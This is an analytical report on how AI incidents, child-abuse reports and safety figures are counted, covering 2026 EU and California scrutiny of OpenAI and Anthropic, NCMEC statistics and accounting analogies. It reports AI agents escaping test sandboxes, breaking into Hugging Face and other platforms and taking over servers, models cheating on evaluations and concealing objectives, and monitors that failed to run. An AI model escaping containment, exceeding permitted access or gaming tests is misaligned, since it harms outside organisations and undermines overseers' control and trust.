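Both companies briefed the Commission in July, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they also gave it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

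*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If so, the Commission could act against a company even if the incident was not reportable. Since 2 August, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

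The number of investigations also depends on definitions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as already investigating the two companies. In December, the Commission's spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A count of official investigations that autumn could therefore be two or zero, depending on whether it included requests for information.

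### From zero to ten

The table counts OpenAI's two cases, Hugging Face and the wiki, and Anthropic's four.

| What counts as an incident | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, if the deception clause does not apply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California, if the clause covers the Hugging Face case | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EU, if the exemption covers all the activity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU, if it covers none of it and every intrusion is serious | 2 | 4 | 6 |
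| Each outside system that agents entered | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The last row assumes that each of Anthropic's incidents involved one outside system. For OpenAI, it includes Hugging Face and four other platforms that agents entered, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026). Anthropic has more incidents in the fourth row, but OpenAI's agents entered more systems, so the ranking of the two companies depends on the unit counted. Neither row reflects the severity of what happened, such as OpenAI's agents breaking out of a sandbox and taking over servers.

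The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem of what to count when it put agents through a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Those could be 19 incidents, 10 incidents, or one flawed exercise. The institute found no real-world harm, so probably none would qualify under the harm-based clauses of the state laws.

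### What California's first summary will show

From 1 January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with redactions.

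If no developer filed a report for 2026, the summary could accurately show no incidents reported by developers, even though their agents broke into several organisations that year. Members of the public can also submit reports, which may affect the total. If 20 people reported the Hugging Face break-in and the office reviewed every submission, it would have 20 reports about at most one incident. The statute does not specify whether the summary should count reports or incidents, nor does it require a breakdown by type.

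*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a guide to carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies choose and disclose their own methods for managing risk, and public bodies check what the companies claim. The report says that how incident information is triaged is one of the early choices that will shape California's risk management for years. It also says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

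Triage matters less if few events meet the definition of a "critical safety incident", and California's law has no regular process for revising that definition. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover "critical safety incident". New York's yearly report, by contrast, must include any recommended changes to that state's law as a whole.

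### Why a rising count may be good news

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Suppose agents escape from a company's tests ten times in one year and its monitors catch 20 percent of the escapes. The company reports two. The next year it improves both its sandboxes and its monitors, so agents escape five times and the monitors catch 80 percent. It now reports four, twice as many as the year before, even though the number of escapes fell by half.

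In 2026, Anthropic's total rose from three to four because the company searched more transcripts, and the additional incident dated from January. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. A company that had no monitors, and whose victims were less observant, might have reported no incidents.

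When KQED covered the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of this kind. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had such failures without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one within days.

Late discovery can also push an incident into the next year's total, because California's summary will group incidents by when the office reviewed them. A count would be easier to interpret if it came with the date of each event, how the company found it, and how much activity the company had searched.

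### Broad and narrow definitions

Arnold and Llerena argue for a much broader definition. A developer often can't know whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an event shows increased risk, until someone investigates, yet California requires both before a report is due. They also point out that governments would learn little they didn't already know from a law limited to mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify on all three grounds.

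One argument for narrower definitions is that broad ones could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest evaluations. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of them, the rate in the UK institute's exercise, a rule that covered every such run would produce 800 reports. A narrow definition, such as death or bodily injury, is also easier to apply consistently, so two companies are less likely to report similar events differently.

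In the Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warned that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed. Almost everything the public knows about the summer's break-ins came from voluntary disclosure. If reporting more incidents brings fines or bad publicity, a company has a reason to look for them less thoroughly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission tries to limit this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

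The broad approach has the stronger case as long as reports stay short. California requires so little information that filing a few dozen more reports would take a large developer almost no effort, and Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They would also let companies combine and anonymise routine reports, so there would be fewer reports and companies would be penalised less for looking for incidents. But a weakness of their broad test is that "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected, so a company that had seen dozens of escapes could decide that another was no longer worth reporting.

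## Public counts of AI incidents and abuse reports

Public databases and hotlines don't use the legal definitions of an incident, and their totals are far larger than the handful of cases those definitions might cover. A total can count events, reports of events, news articles, files or user accounts. Depending on the unit, one event can add one or hundreds to the total. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about scammers who used AI-made videos of him to convince fans that they were in touch with him privately. Stanford HAI describes the scams as a single example of an AI incident. Counts of the fake accounts, videos, victims or news stories would each give a different number.

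The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. Its published data show how much counts in such units can differ. The table uses totals from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

| Unit | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports | 21.3 million |
| Files in companies' reports | 61.8 million |
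| Images among those files | 29.4 million |
| Different images | 13.9 million |

More than half of the images were repeats. Images of one child have appeared over 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC. A count of user accounts can be much lower than a count of images. The 21,437 images Amazon reported from its photo storage service in 2025 came from 3,069 accounts.

### Two databases of AI incidents

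Editors of the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, decide what counts as one incident. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document, which the database calls a report, and editors attach it to an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, its notice becomes another report on the same incident. Editors can record a coordinated campaign as one incident and also give one of its episodes a separate record, but they should not create a record for every post, image or target. By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), but fewer incidents, because many incidents have several reports.

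The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies on software and on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor's definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024).

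| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
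| Hazard | An "issue", meaning an alleged harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has detected yet | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Recent count | 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 435 in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month |

Both counts come from Stanford HAI, which gives monthly figures for the OECD monitor but no total for 2025. If the six-month average covers August to January, the monitor recorded about 1,500 incidents in the last five months of 2025, or roughly 300 a month. The AI Incident Database averaged 30 a month over the year, about a tenth as many.

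The definitions explain little of this gap, and one difference between them should narrow it. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, such as a fraud that a bank employee stops at the last moment, while the OECD would call that a hazard. But the OECD's definition also covers the development of AI and breaches of intellectual property rights, so a dispute over copyrighted training data could count. The AI Incident Database's editors would normally exclude it, because they ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

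Most of the difference probably comes from how the two collect their records. The OECD's software processes articles in many languages, while the AI Incident Database's editors work more slowly and, as Stanford HAI notes, mostly see English-language media and prominent cases. The editors also merge more reports. They would treat a break-in, a lawsuit about it and an official inquiry as one incident, but software that groups articles by their content might count three. Editors can also group similar events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", a further event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms, so a chatbot that misleads a hundred people in the same way need not produce a hundred full incident records.

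Stanford HAI uses the AI Incident Database as its main source because the database's records are more stable. That seems right for following a trend, although editors keep adding older cases, so the total for 2025 may still rise. The OECD monitor is better for finding events outside the English-speaking world, but its trend has a break in November 2024, when the OECD changed its method, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Both counts also rise when journalists pay more attention to AI, even if AI does no more harm.

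### The jump in AI-related abuse reports

Under the AI Incident Database's rules, abuse images in data gathered for AI training would not count as an AI incident, because no AI system caused the harm, but NCMEC has counted them as AI-related. Its reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick it when a report concerns an image made by AI, a written request for one, a known abuse image that a user uploaded to an AI tool, or an image in training data.

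In July 2025, the New York Times published NCMEC's figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Amazon had made 380,000 of those reports. The following January, a Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), revealed that Amazon's reports came from scanning data for its AI models and that none concerned AI-generated material. At least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

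NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, and 1,098,047 of them came from Amazon's scanning of training data. Amazon compared each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hashes of known abuse images. Loose matching can catch cropped or resized copies, but it also catches unrelated pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

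In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry, Amazon (2026) said that its staff had reviewed the matches, confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6 percent of the total. Nearly all of the reports involved neither AI-made images, as people had first assumed, nor known images of real victims, as they assumed after the Bloomberg story.

Amazon's threshold made sense for cleaning training data. Amazon scanned billions of items, so it lost almost nothing by wrongly discarding a million of them. But a false report takes up the time of NCMEC and the police, so reporting a file may require a stronger match than deleting it. Amazon used one threshold for both purposes and had nobody check the matches before reporting them.

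Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, which made them "inactionable". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not even include the file or its hash. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports.

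Amazon replied in January that the way it obtained the data left it without the details that would make a report useful. By April it had given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for confirmed images, so some of the missing information was recoverable.

### The trend without Amazon

On its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, NCMEC has since revised its 2025 total from 1.5 million reports to more than 400,000, but it still gives 67,000 for 2024. That figure may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division made that year. The last row below assumes that it includes all of them and that Amazon made no such reports in 2023.

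| Amazon's reports | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | 14-fold | 22-fold |
| Left out of 2025 only | 4,700 | 67,000 | 400,000 | 14-fold | 6-fold |
| Left out of 2024 and 2025 | 4,700 | 36,000 | 400,000 | 8-fold | 11-fold |

Growth slows in NCMEC's current series (the middle row) but speeds up when Amazon is removed from both years. Nobody outside NCMEC and Amazon can tell which trend is right without knowing how many of Amazon's 2024 reports had the AI label.

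Even a six-fold rise is steep. In March, NCMEC counted about 182,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, in which people possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026). That figure makes it harder to maintain Pfefferkorn's January conclusion that reports of such material were very low in volume and had never risen massively.

But that number depends on a broad category. About 145,000 of the reports concern people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file, without a text prompt. Another 30,000 concern people who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate abuse material, and some of those attempts presumably failed. Only about 7,000 concern people who clearly generated or possessed AI-made material. So AI-made images account for between 0.5 and 12 percent of the original 1.5 million reports, plus an unknown part of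 the 200,000 that NCMEC cannot classify. NCMEC has published no such breakdown for 2024, so there is no trend to calculate for AI-made images alone.

### Why a careful company can look worse

Suppose three developers gather identical training data, each set containing 1,000 abuse images, and have access to a tool that detects 90 percent of the abuse images it scans. The first developer scans everything, reports 900 images and trains on the remaining 100. The second scans a tenth of its data, reports 90 images and trains on 910. The third scans nothing, reports nothing and trains on all 1,000. Ranking the developers from fewest reports to most would put the most careful one last.

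US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material only once they become aware of it. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported what they found. Meta said it scans but did not comment on whether it had found anything, and Anthropic said it scans and had not reported any such material from its training data. Anthropic's lack of reports could reflect cleaner data, a smaller dataset, a stricter threshold or less thorough scanning.

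Amazon is an imperfect example of a company whose diligence made it look worse, since most of what it reported was wrong. But it did search, and Pfefferkorn pointed out that people who misread its total could have thought its products were unusually prone to generating abuse images. The incident databases are similarly biased against companies that disclose problems. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed their agents' break-ins, so journalists could write about them and database editors could record them. A company that kept quiet about the same events would probably have no entry.

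A high count can also make a company look good. NCMEC complained to Grassley that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit, while millions of those reports lack basic information. If the public takes a large number as a sign of vigilance, a company benefits from submitting more reports, whether or not they are useful.

A new law can raise the number of abuse reports without any increase in abuse, just as greater diligence can. In 2024, the REPORT Act began requiring platforms to report child sex trafficking. Platforms made 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the higher number a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening.

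### Rates, search effort and categories

The usual remedy is to divide the number of incidents by exposure, the amount of activity that could have led to harm. McGregor wants to know whether AI is becoming safer on a "miles traveled basis", as one can ask of driverless cars, whose crashes may increase only because more of them are on the road. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a mile. If each conversation counts once, whether it is about a recipe or suicide, a developer could lower its rate by attracting more people who want recipes. Harm can also grow while the rate falls. If incidents per conversation halve while the number of conversations quadruples, the number of incidents doubles.

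For a search of training data, the natural rate to report is confirmed abuse images per item scanned. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. The rate would be about 2.2 confirmed images per million items if that means two billion, and about 0.5 if it means nine billion. Even if a company reported an exact total, it could lower its rate by scanning large amounts of material unlikely to contain abuse images.

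A company can also publish what it scanned, how close a match had to be, whether people checked the results and what share they confirmed. If Amazon had published those four facts in early 2025, few people would have thought its reports were about AI-made images. But these facts do not show what the search missed. Comparing hashes finds only images that are already on a list, so a company could scan everything it has and still miss every newly made image.

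Separate categories would have prevented much of the confusion, and Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace its single box. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff's office (2026) asked for the AI-related reports to be split into enticement, abuse material and trafficking. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a redesign that would take several years, but that the usefulness of any form depends on what companies enter in it. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000.

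Reports that can't be categorized can also outnumber those in any single category. In March, NCMEC counted 133,000 reports with too little information to show how AI was involved. Its current page lists more than 200,000, about half of all AI-related reports excluding Amazon's. If companies start filling in the form properly, some of these reports will move into the other categories, which will grow even if the abuse has not changed.

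Better reporting will also change the 2026 totals. Amazon now has people check each match before the company reports it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). If Amazon finds as much abuse material as it did in 2025, its reports from training data will fall from 1.1 million to about 4,400. Discord, a chat platform, is combining its reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, so its count may also fall even if abuse on the platform does not.

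## How other reporting rules handled the same problem

Regulators in other fields have spent decades on figures that companies define. Accountants had to decide what counts as research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to deal with profit measures that companies invented. The European Union set rules for calculating the green share of a bank's assets, and the US government defined which workplace injuries count. Each rule made some figures easier to compare, but companies could still make use of the choices it left open.

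### What accountants count as research

Until the mid-1970s, an American company could record its research spending as an asset and spread the cost over later years, which raised its current profit. Another company with the same spending might deduct it all at once. In 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, required companies to deduct research and development costs in the year they incurred them and to disclose the total.

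That rule, now called ASC 730, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that a company hopes to use in a new or significantly better product or process. It defines development as turning such knowledge into a plan or design. It excludes quality control during commercial production, routine testing and routine improvements to an existing product.

IAS 38, the international standard, makes a similar distinction but treats development differently. Once a project meets six conditions, including technical feasibility and likely future profit, the company must record further development costs as an asset. Managers judge when a project meets those conditions, so they keep some of their earlier discretion.

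The OECD's *Frascati Manual* covers national research statistics rather than company accounts. To count as R&D under the manual, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. None of the three texts has a category for AI safety, so the table applies their general wording.

| Safety work | ASC 730 | IAS 38 | *Frascati Manual* |
|---|---|---|---|
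| Looking for a new way to detect deception | Research | Research | R&D |
| Building a new kind of safeguard classifier | Development | Development, possibly an asset | R&D if the outcome is uncertain |
| Running that classifier on customers' requests | Neither | Neither | Not R&D |
| Running standard tests on a model before release | Probably development | Probably development | Arguable |
| Repeating those tests on a model already on sale | Neither | Neither | Not R&D |

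Running a classifier on customers' requests resembles quality control in a factory. It may be essential, but nobody expects to learn anything new from it. Accountants would therefore support Anthropic's decision to leave its classifiers out of its estimate that safety takes 6 percent of research compute. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training runs would probably count as R&D because it is a cost of doing research, but the same monitor would not count if it were used on customers' conversations.

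The *Frascati Manual* counts drug trials before approval as R&D, but counts later trials only if they bring a further scientific advance. Routine evaluations of AI models could change category in much the same way on the day a model goes on sale, because earlier evaluations help to finish the product, while later ones check a product that already exists.

These definitions classify work by stage and novelty rather than purpose, so they can't separate safety research from capabilities research. The *Frascati Manual* does classify government research budgets by purpose, and it assigns a programme with several aims to its main one. Under that rule, an AI developer would count each mixed-purpose project entirely as safety or entirely as capabilities, instead of splitting it between the two. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably and also makes it easier to sell would then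 probably count as capabilities work.

Shared costs leave more room for choice. ASC 730 requires companies to include a reasonable allocation of indirect costs but gives no formula. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on buildings, security and other things that all its teams use. If its safety researchers are 4 percent of staff and use 6 percent of its compute, their share is $40 million by headcount and $60 million by compute. Either method seems reasonable if the company uses it consistently.

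Companies can relabel spending when money depends on how it is classified, as happened under a Chinese tax policy. China taxed qualifying companies' profits at 15 percent instead of 25 percent if their R&D reached a set share of sales, which was 3, 4 or 6 percent depending on the company's size. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of reported R&D, though real research also rose. A rule that rewarded AI developers for reaching a certain share of safety work would tempt them to relabel work in the same way.

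A missing figure is also hard to interpret. Ping-Sheng Koh and David Reeb found in 2015 that 10.5 percent of US companies that left R&D spending out of their accounts had obtained patents, a much higher share than among companies that reported spending nothing. A developer that publishes no safety share may likewise be doing a good deal of safety work.

Standard accounts do help with the denominator. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, had to publish detailed accounts. From these, Epoch AI calculated that R&D compute made up 45 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 59 percent at Z.ai. It estimated Anthropic's share for 2025 at 42 percent from press reports, but called that estimate "somewhat speculative" because it was unsure which accounting methods the reported figures used. Epoch AI's categories are R&D compute, other compute, staff and other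 costs, so safety spending is spread across all of them and not shown separately.

### Profit measures that companies define themselves

In the late 1990s, many companies led their press releases with "pro forma" profits, which left out whatever costs they considered unusual. Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts announced a profit of 63 cents a share for the third quarter of 1999, above the 54 cents that analysts expected. The company disclosed that this figure excluded a one-time charge of $81.4 million, but not that it included a one-time gain of $17.2 million. Without the gain, the company would have missed the forecast. The SEC brought its first case about pro forma earnings over this release in 2002.

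Regulation G, in force since 2003, lets companies keep publishing financial measures that depart from standard accounting, but they must also give the closest standard figure and show, item by item, how to get from one to the other. Item 10(e), a related rule for documents filed with the SEC, requires companies to present the standard figure at least as prominently and explain why their own measure is useful. It also bars companies from calling a cost non-recurring if a similar one occurred in the previous two years or is likely in the next two.

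Under SEC staff guidance, a measure can mislead if it removes one-time losses but keeps one-time gains, as Trump Hotels did, or if it leaves out normal cash costs of running the business. It can also mislead if the company changes the calculation between periods without saying so.

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 show how much the adjustments matter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16,956 million. The company attributed the swing from profit to loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. A few days before the results came out, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited Bloomberg's figure of an "adjusted operating margin of 11%" for the same quarter.

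| Calculation | Operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | Loss of $567 million | −3.3 percent |
| Without the donation charges | Profit of $1,433 million | 8.5 percent |
| Also without short-term compute | Profit of $6,433 million | 38 percent |

A margin of 11 percent implies a profit of almost $1.9 billion, so the donation charges could account for most of the gap, with other adjustments making up the remaining $0.4 billion or so. Leaving out the donation charges is defensible because no cash left the company. The last row is hypothetical, and SEC staff would probably object to it because an AI company cannot operate without compute. A reconciliation lets investors accept one adjustment and reject another.

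The evidence on Regulation G is mixed. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay found in 2008 that the costs companies excluded after the SEC intervened were less likely to recur, which was an improvement. But they also found signs that managers had moved ordinary expenses into special items, where excluding them looked more legitimate. The share of companies in the S&P 500 share index using non-standard measures rose from 59 percent in 1996 to 97 percent in 2017, according to the research firm Audit Analytics.

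Later cases show that a reconciliation is reliable only if the items in it are sorted correctly. In 2023 DXC Technology, an IT services company, paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had wrongly classified tens of millions of dollars of expenses as merger and reorganisation costs, which it excluded from its adjusted profit. The SEC said DXC had no adequate written policy for deciding which expenses belonged in that category. A developer that sorts thousands of computing jobs into safety and capabilities without written rules could make the same mistake.

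The closest AI equivalent is a safety share that leaves out or adds disputed categories, such as mixed-purpose work. But Regulation G depends on a standard profit figure that every company must calculate, and AI developers have no standard safety figure to reconcile theirs to. The regulation also covers only financial measures, so a share of chip-hours or staff would come under the SEC's looser 2020 guidance on performance metrics.

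### The green asset ratio

Banks used to announce large totals for "sustainable finance" using their own definitions. The European Union responded by creating a taxonomy, a legal list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable, with technical tests for each. It then required large banks to publish a green asset ratio, which divides the assets that finance those activities by the bank's "covered assets".

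Covered assets originally included loans to small companies and to companies outside the EU. The rules barred these loans from the numerator, however green they were, because the borrowers did not have to publish the information a bank would need to check them. But the loans still counted in the denominator, so a bank's ratio depended heavily on who its customers were.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of covered assets. Loans to small and foreign companies, which can't qualify as green, make up €40 billion. The other €60 billion can qualify, and €6 billion of it is green. The bank's ratio of green assets to covered assets is 6 percent, and it could not exceed 60 percent even if every loan the bank made were green. A second bank also has €100 billion of covered assets but lends mostly to small companies, so only €20 billion can qualify, and €2 billion of that is green. Its ratio is 2 percent,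 although both banks have the same share of green assets, a tenth, among those that can qualify.

A bank could also raise its ratio without making any new green loans. If the first bank cut its lending to small companies by €20 billion, its ratio would rise to 7.5 percent (6 out of 80).

In 2021 the European Banking Authority estimated an average green asset ratio of 7.9 percent for a sample of 29 banks. In the first official ratios, published in 2024, most large banks reported figures in the low single digits. The ratio replaced flattering totals with a stricter number, but banks complained, with some justice, that it reflected their customers' reporting duties more than their own lending.

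In July 2025 the European Commission adopted a change that lets banks exclude loans to companies not covered by the sustainability reporting rules from the ratio's denominator. The change applied from January 2026, and banks could still use the old method in their reports for 2025. They may also skip the detailed figures until the end of 2027 if they don't claim that their activities meet the taxonomy. Early in 2026, the EU limited its sustainability reporting rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly sales, so fewer loans now fall within the ratio.

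For the first bank, suppose the new size limit removes another €20 billion of assets, including €1 billion of green ones.

| Rule | Green assets | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €6 billion | €100 billion | 6 percent |
| Barred loans removed from the denominator | €6 billion | €60 billion | 10 percent |
| Fewer companies covered as well | €5 billion | €40 billion | 12.5 percent |

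The ratio more than doubles while the bank's lending stays the same. The new version makes comparisons between banks fairer, but it covers only 40 percent of the original assets, and readers need that percentage too. Under the new version, a bank also can't raise its ratio by making green loans to small companies.

A safety share of research compute has the same mismatch when a developer excludes mixed-purpose work from the numerator but keeps it in the denominator, as Anthropic did for its 6 percent figure. The hypothetical developer described at the start has 40 units of pure safety work and 160 of mixed work out of 1,000. Removing the mixed work from the denominator too would raise its share from 4 to 4.8 percent (40 out of 840). With 600 mixed units, the share would rise from 4 to 10 percent (40 out of 400).

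### Workplace injuries

American employers once followed a voluntary standard that counted only disabling injuries, so a company could improve its record by assigning an injured worker to desk work. A 1970 law set a broader test. Employers must now record work-related injuries and illnesses that involve death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties, a job transfer or medical treatment beyond first aid, along with certain serious diagnoses.

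The recordable rate is:

recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A company whose 500 employees work a million hours and have 10 recordable injuries has a rate of 2.0, or two cases for every 100 full-time employees.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which runs the system, publishes a complete list of treatments that count as first aid. The list includes butterfly bandages and painkillers at over-the-counter strength, while stitches and painkillers at prescription strength count as medical treatment. Because the list leaves little to interpret, two companies' records are more comparable. However, an employer can change its rate by changing the treatment. If 4 of the company's 10 injured workers got bandages instead of stitches and had no other reason to be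 recorded, its rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.2.

More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed for a 2009 US Government Accountability Office report said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment to hide or play down injuries. This is one of the worse outcomes a reporting rule can have, because workers get poorer care so that their employer can publish a better number.

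Bonuses strengthen the temptation to underreport injuries. The Shaw Group was a contractor at nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. It collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses that depended partly on its injury rates. Prosecutors showed that one of its safety managers had kept more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, from being properly recorded between 2004 and 2006. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2013, and the company paid $6.2 million in a settlement.

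Under-reporting is also common without fraud. In 2008, Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared medical claims with official injury logs at 38 construction contractors. The logs were less reliable at the companies that most needed attention. Contractors where workers rated the safety culture poorly had left out 81 percent of the injuries that belonged in the logs, compared with 47 percent at those with a better culture.

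Since 2016, OSHA's rules have barred employers from discouraging injury reports. In 2018 the agency said bonus programmes were acceptable as long as they did not discourage reporting. OSHA can also compare employers' injury logs with medical records, but no outsider can check an AI developer's incident count in this way.

Even an honestly reported injury rate varies by chance. If injuries occur at random, 10 cases in a year are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1 to 3.7. In 2020 the Construction Safety Research Alliance, based at the University of Colorado, examined trillions of hours of work and attributed at least 96 percent of the variation in the rate to chance. AI incident counts are even smaller, so by the same reasoning a developer that finds four incidents in a year might have an underlying average anywhere between one and ten.

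The injury rate most resembles these incident counts and the failure rates in system cards. The distinction between first aid and medical treatment is similar to the one between a borderline answer and a failed one. A developer can also keep an event off the record by examining it less closely, especially where the legal definition depends on whether a model deceived its developer. The injury rate has a large advantage because employers already keep payroll records of hours worked, while AI developers have no agreed unit of exposure.

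### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and announced that it had done so. It published the 6 percent estimate of its safety share on its blog in September and filed the registration statement publicly on 26 October. So it had that estimate when it prepared the document for its stock offering.

The risk section makes up about 30 percent of Anthropic's 240,000-word IPO filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The filing's summary lists 18 risks, including that the models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the models have become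 better at concealing their objectives and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", a warning that bears on every figure a developer publishes about its models' behaviour.

These statements are qualitative. For instance, the filing says that models write "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code, a phrase Nolan quotes without a percentage. Press coverage has concentrated on such warnings and on the company's governance. It does not seem to have reported the share of compute or staff devoted to safety, an attack success rate or a figure for monitoring coverage, though a filing of that length could contain one that reporters did not mention.

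The business figures are much more exact. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers with at least $100,000 of revenue each over the twelve months to September, more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. It states the threshold, the period and the date. Developers could report the number of models tested or transcripts reviewed with the same precision.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, included a new statement about a safety threshold. Rijo reported that Anthropic's internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A week later, Anthropic concluded in the system card for its newest model that the model had not met that definition. The statements are compatible, but investors had to read a separate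 document to learn what the threshold was and where the company thought it stood.

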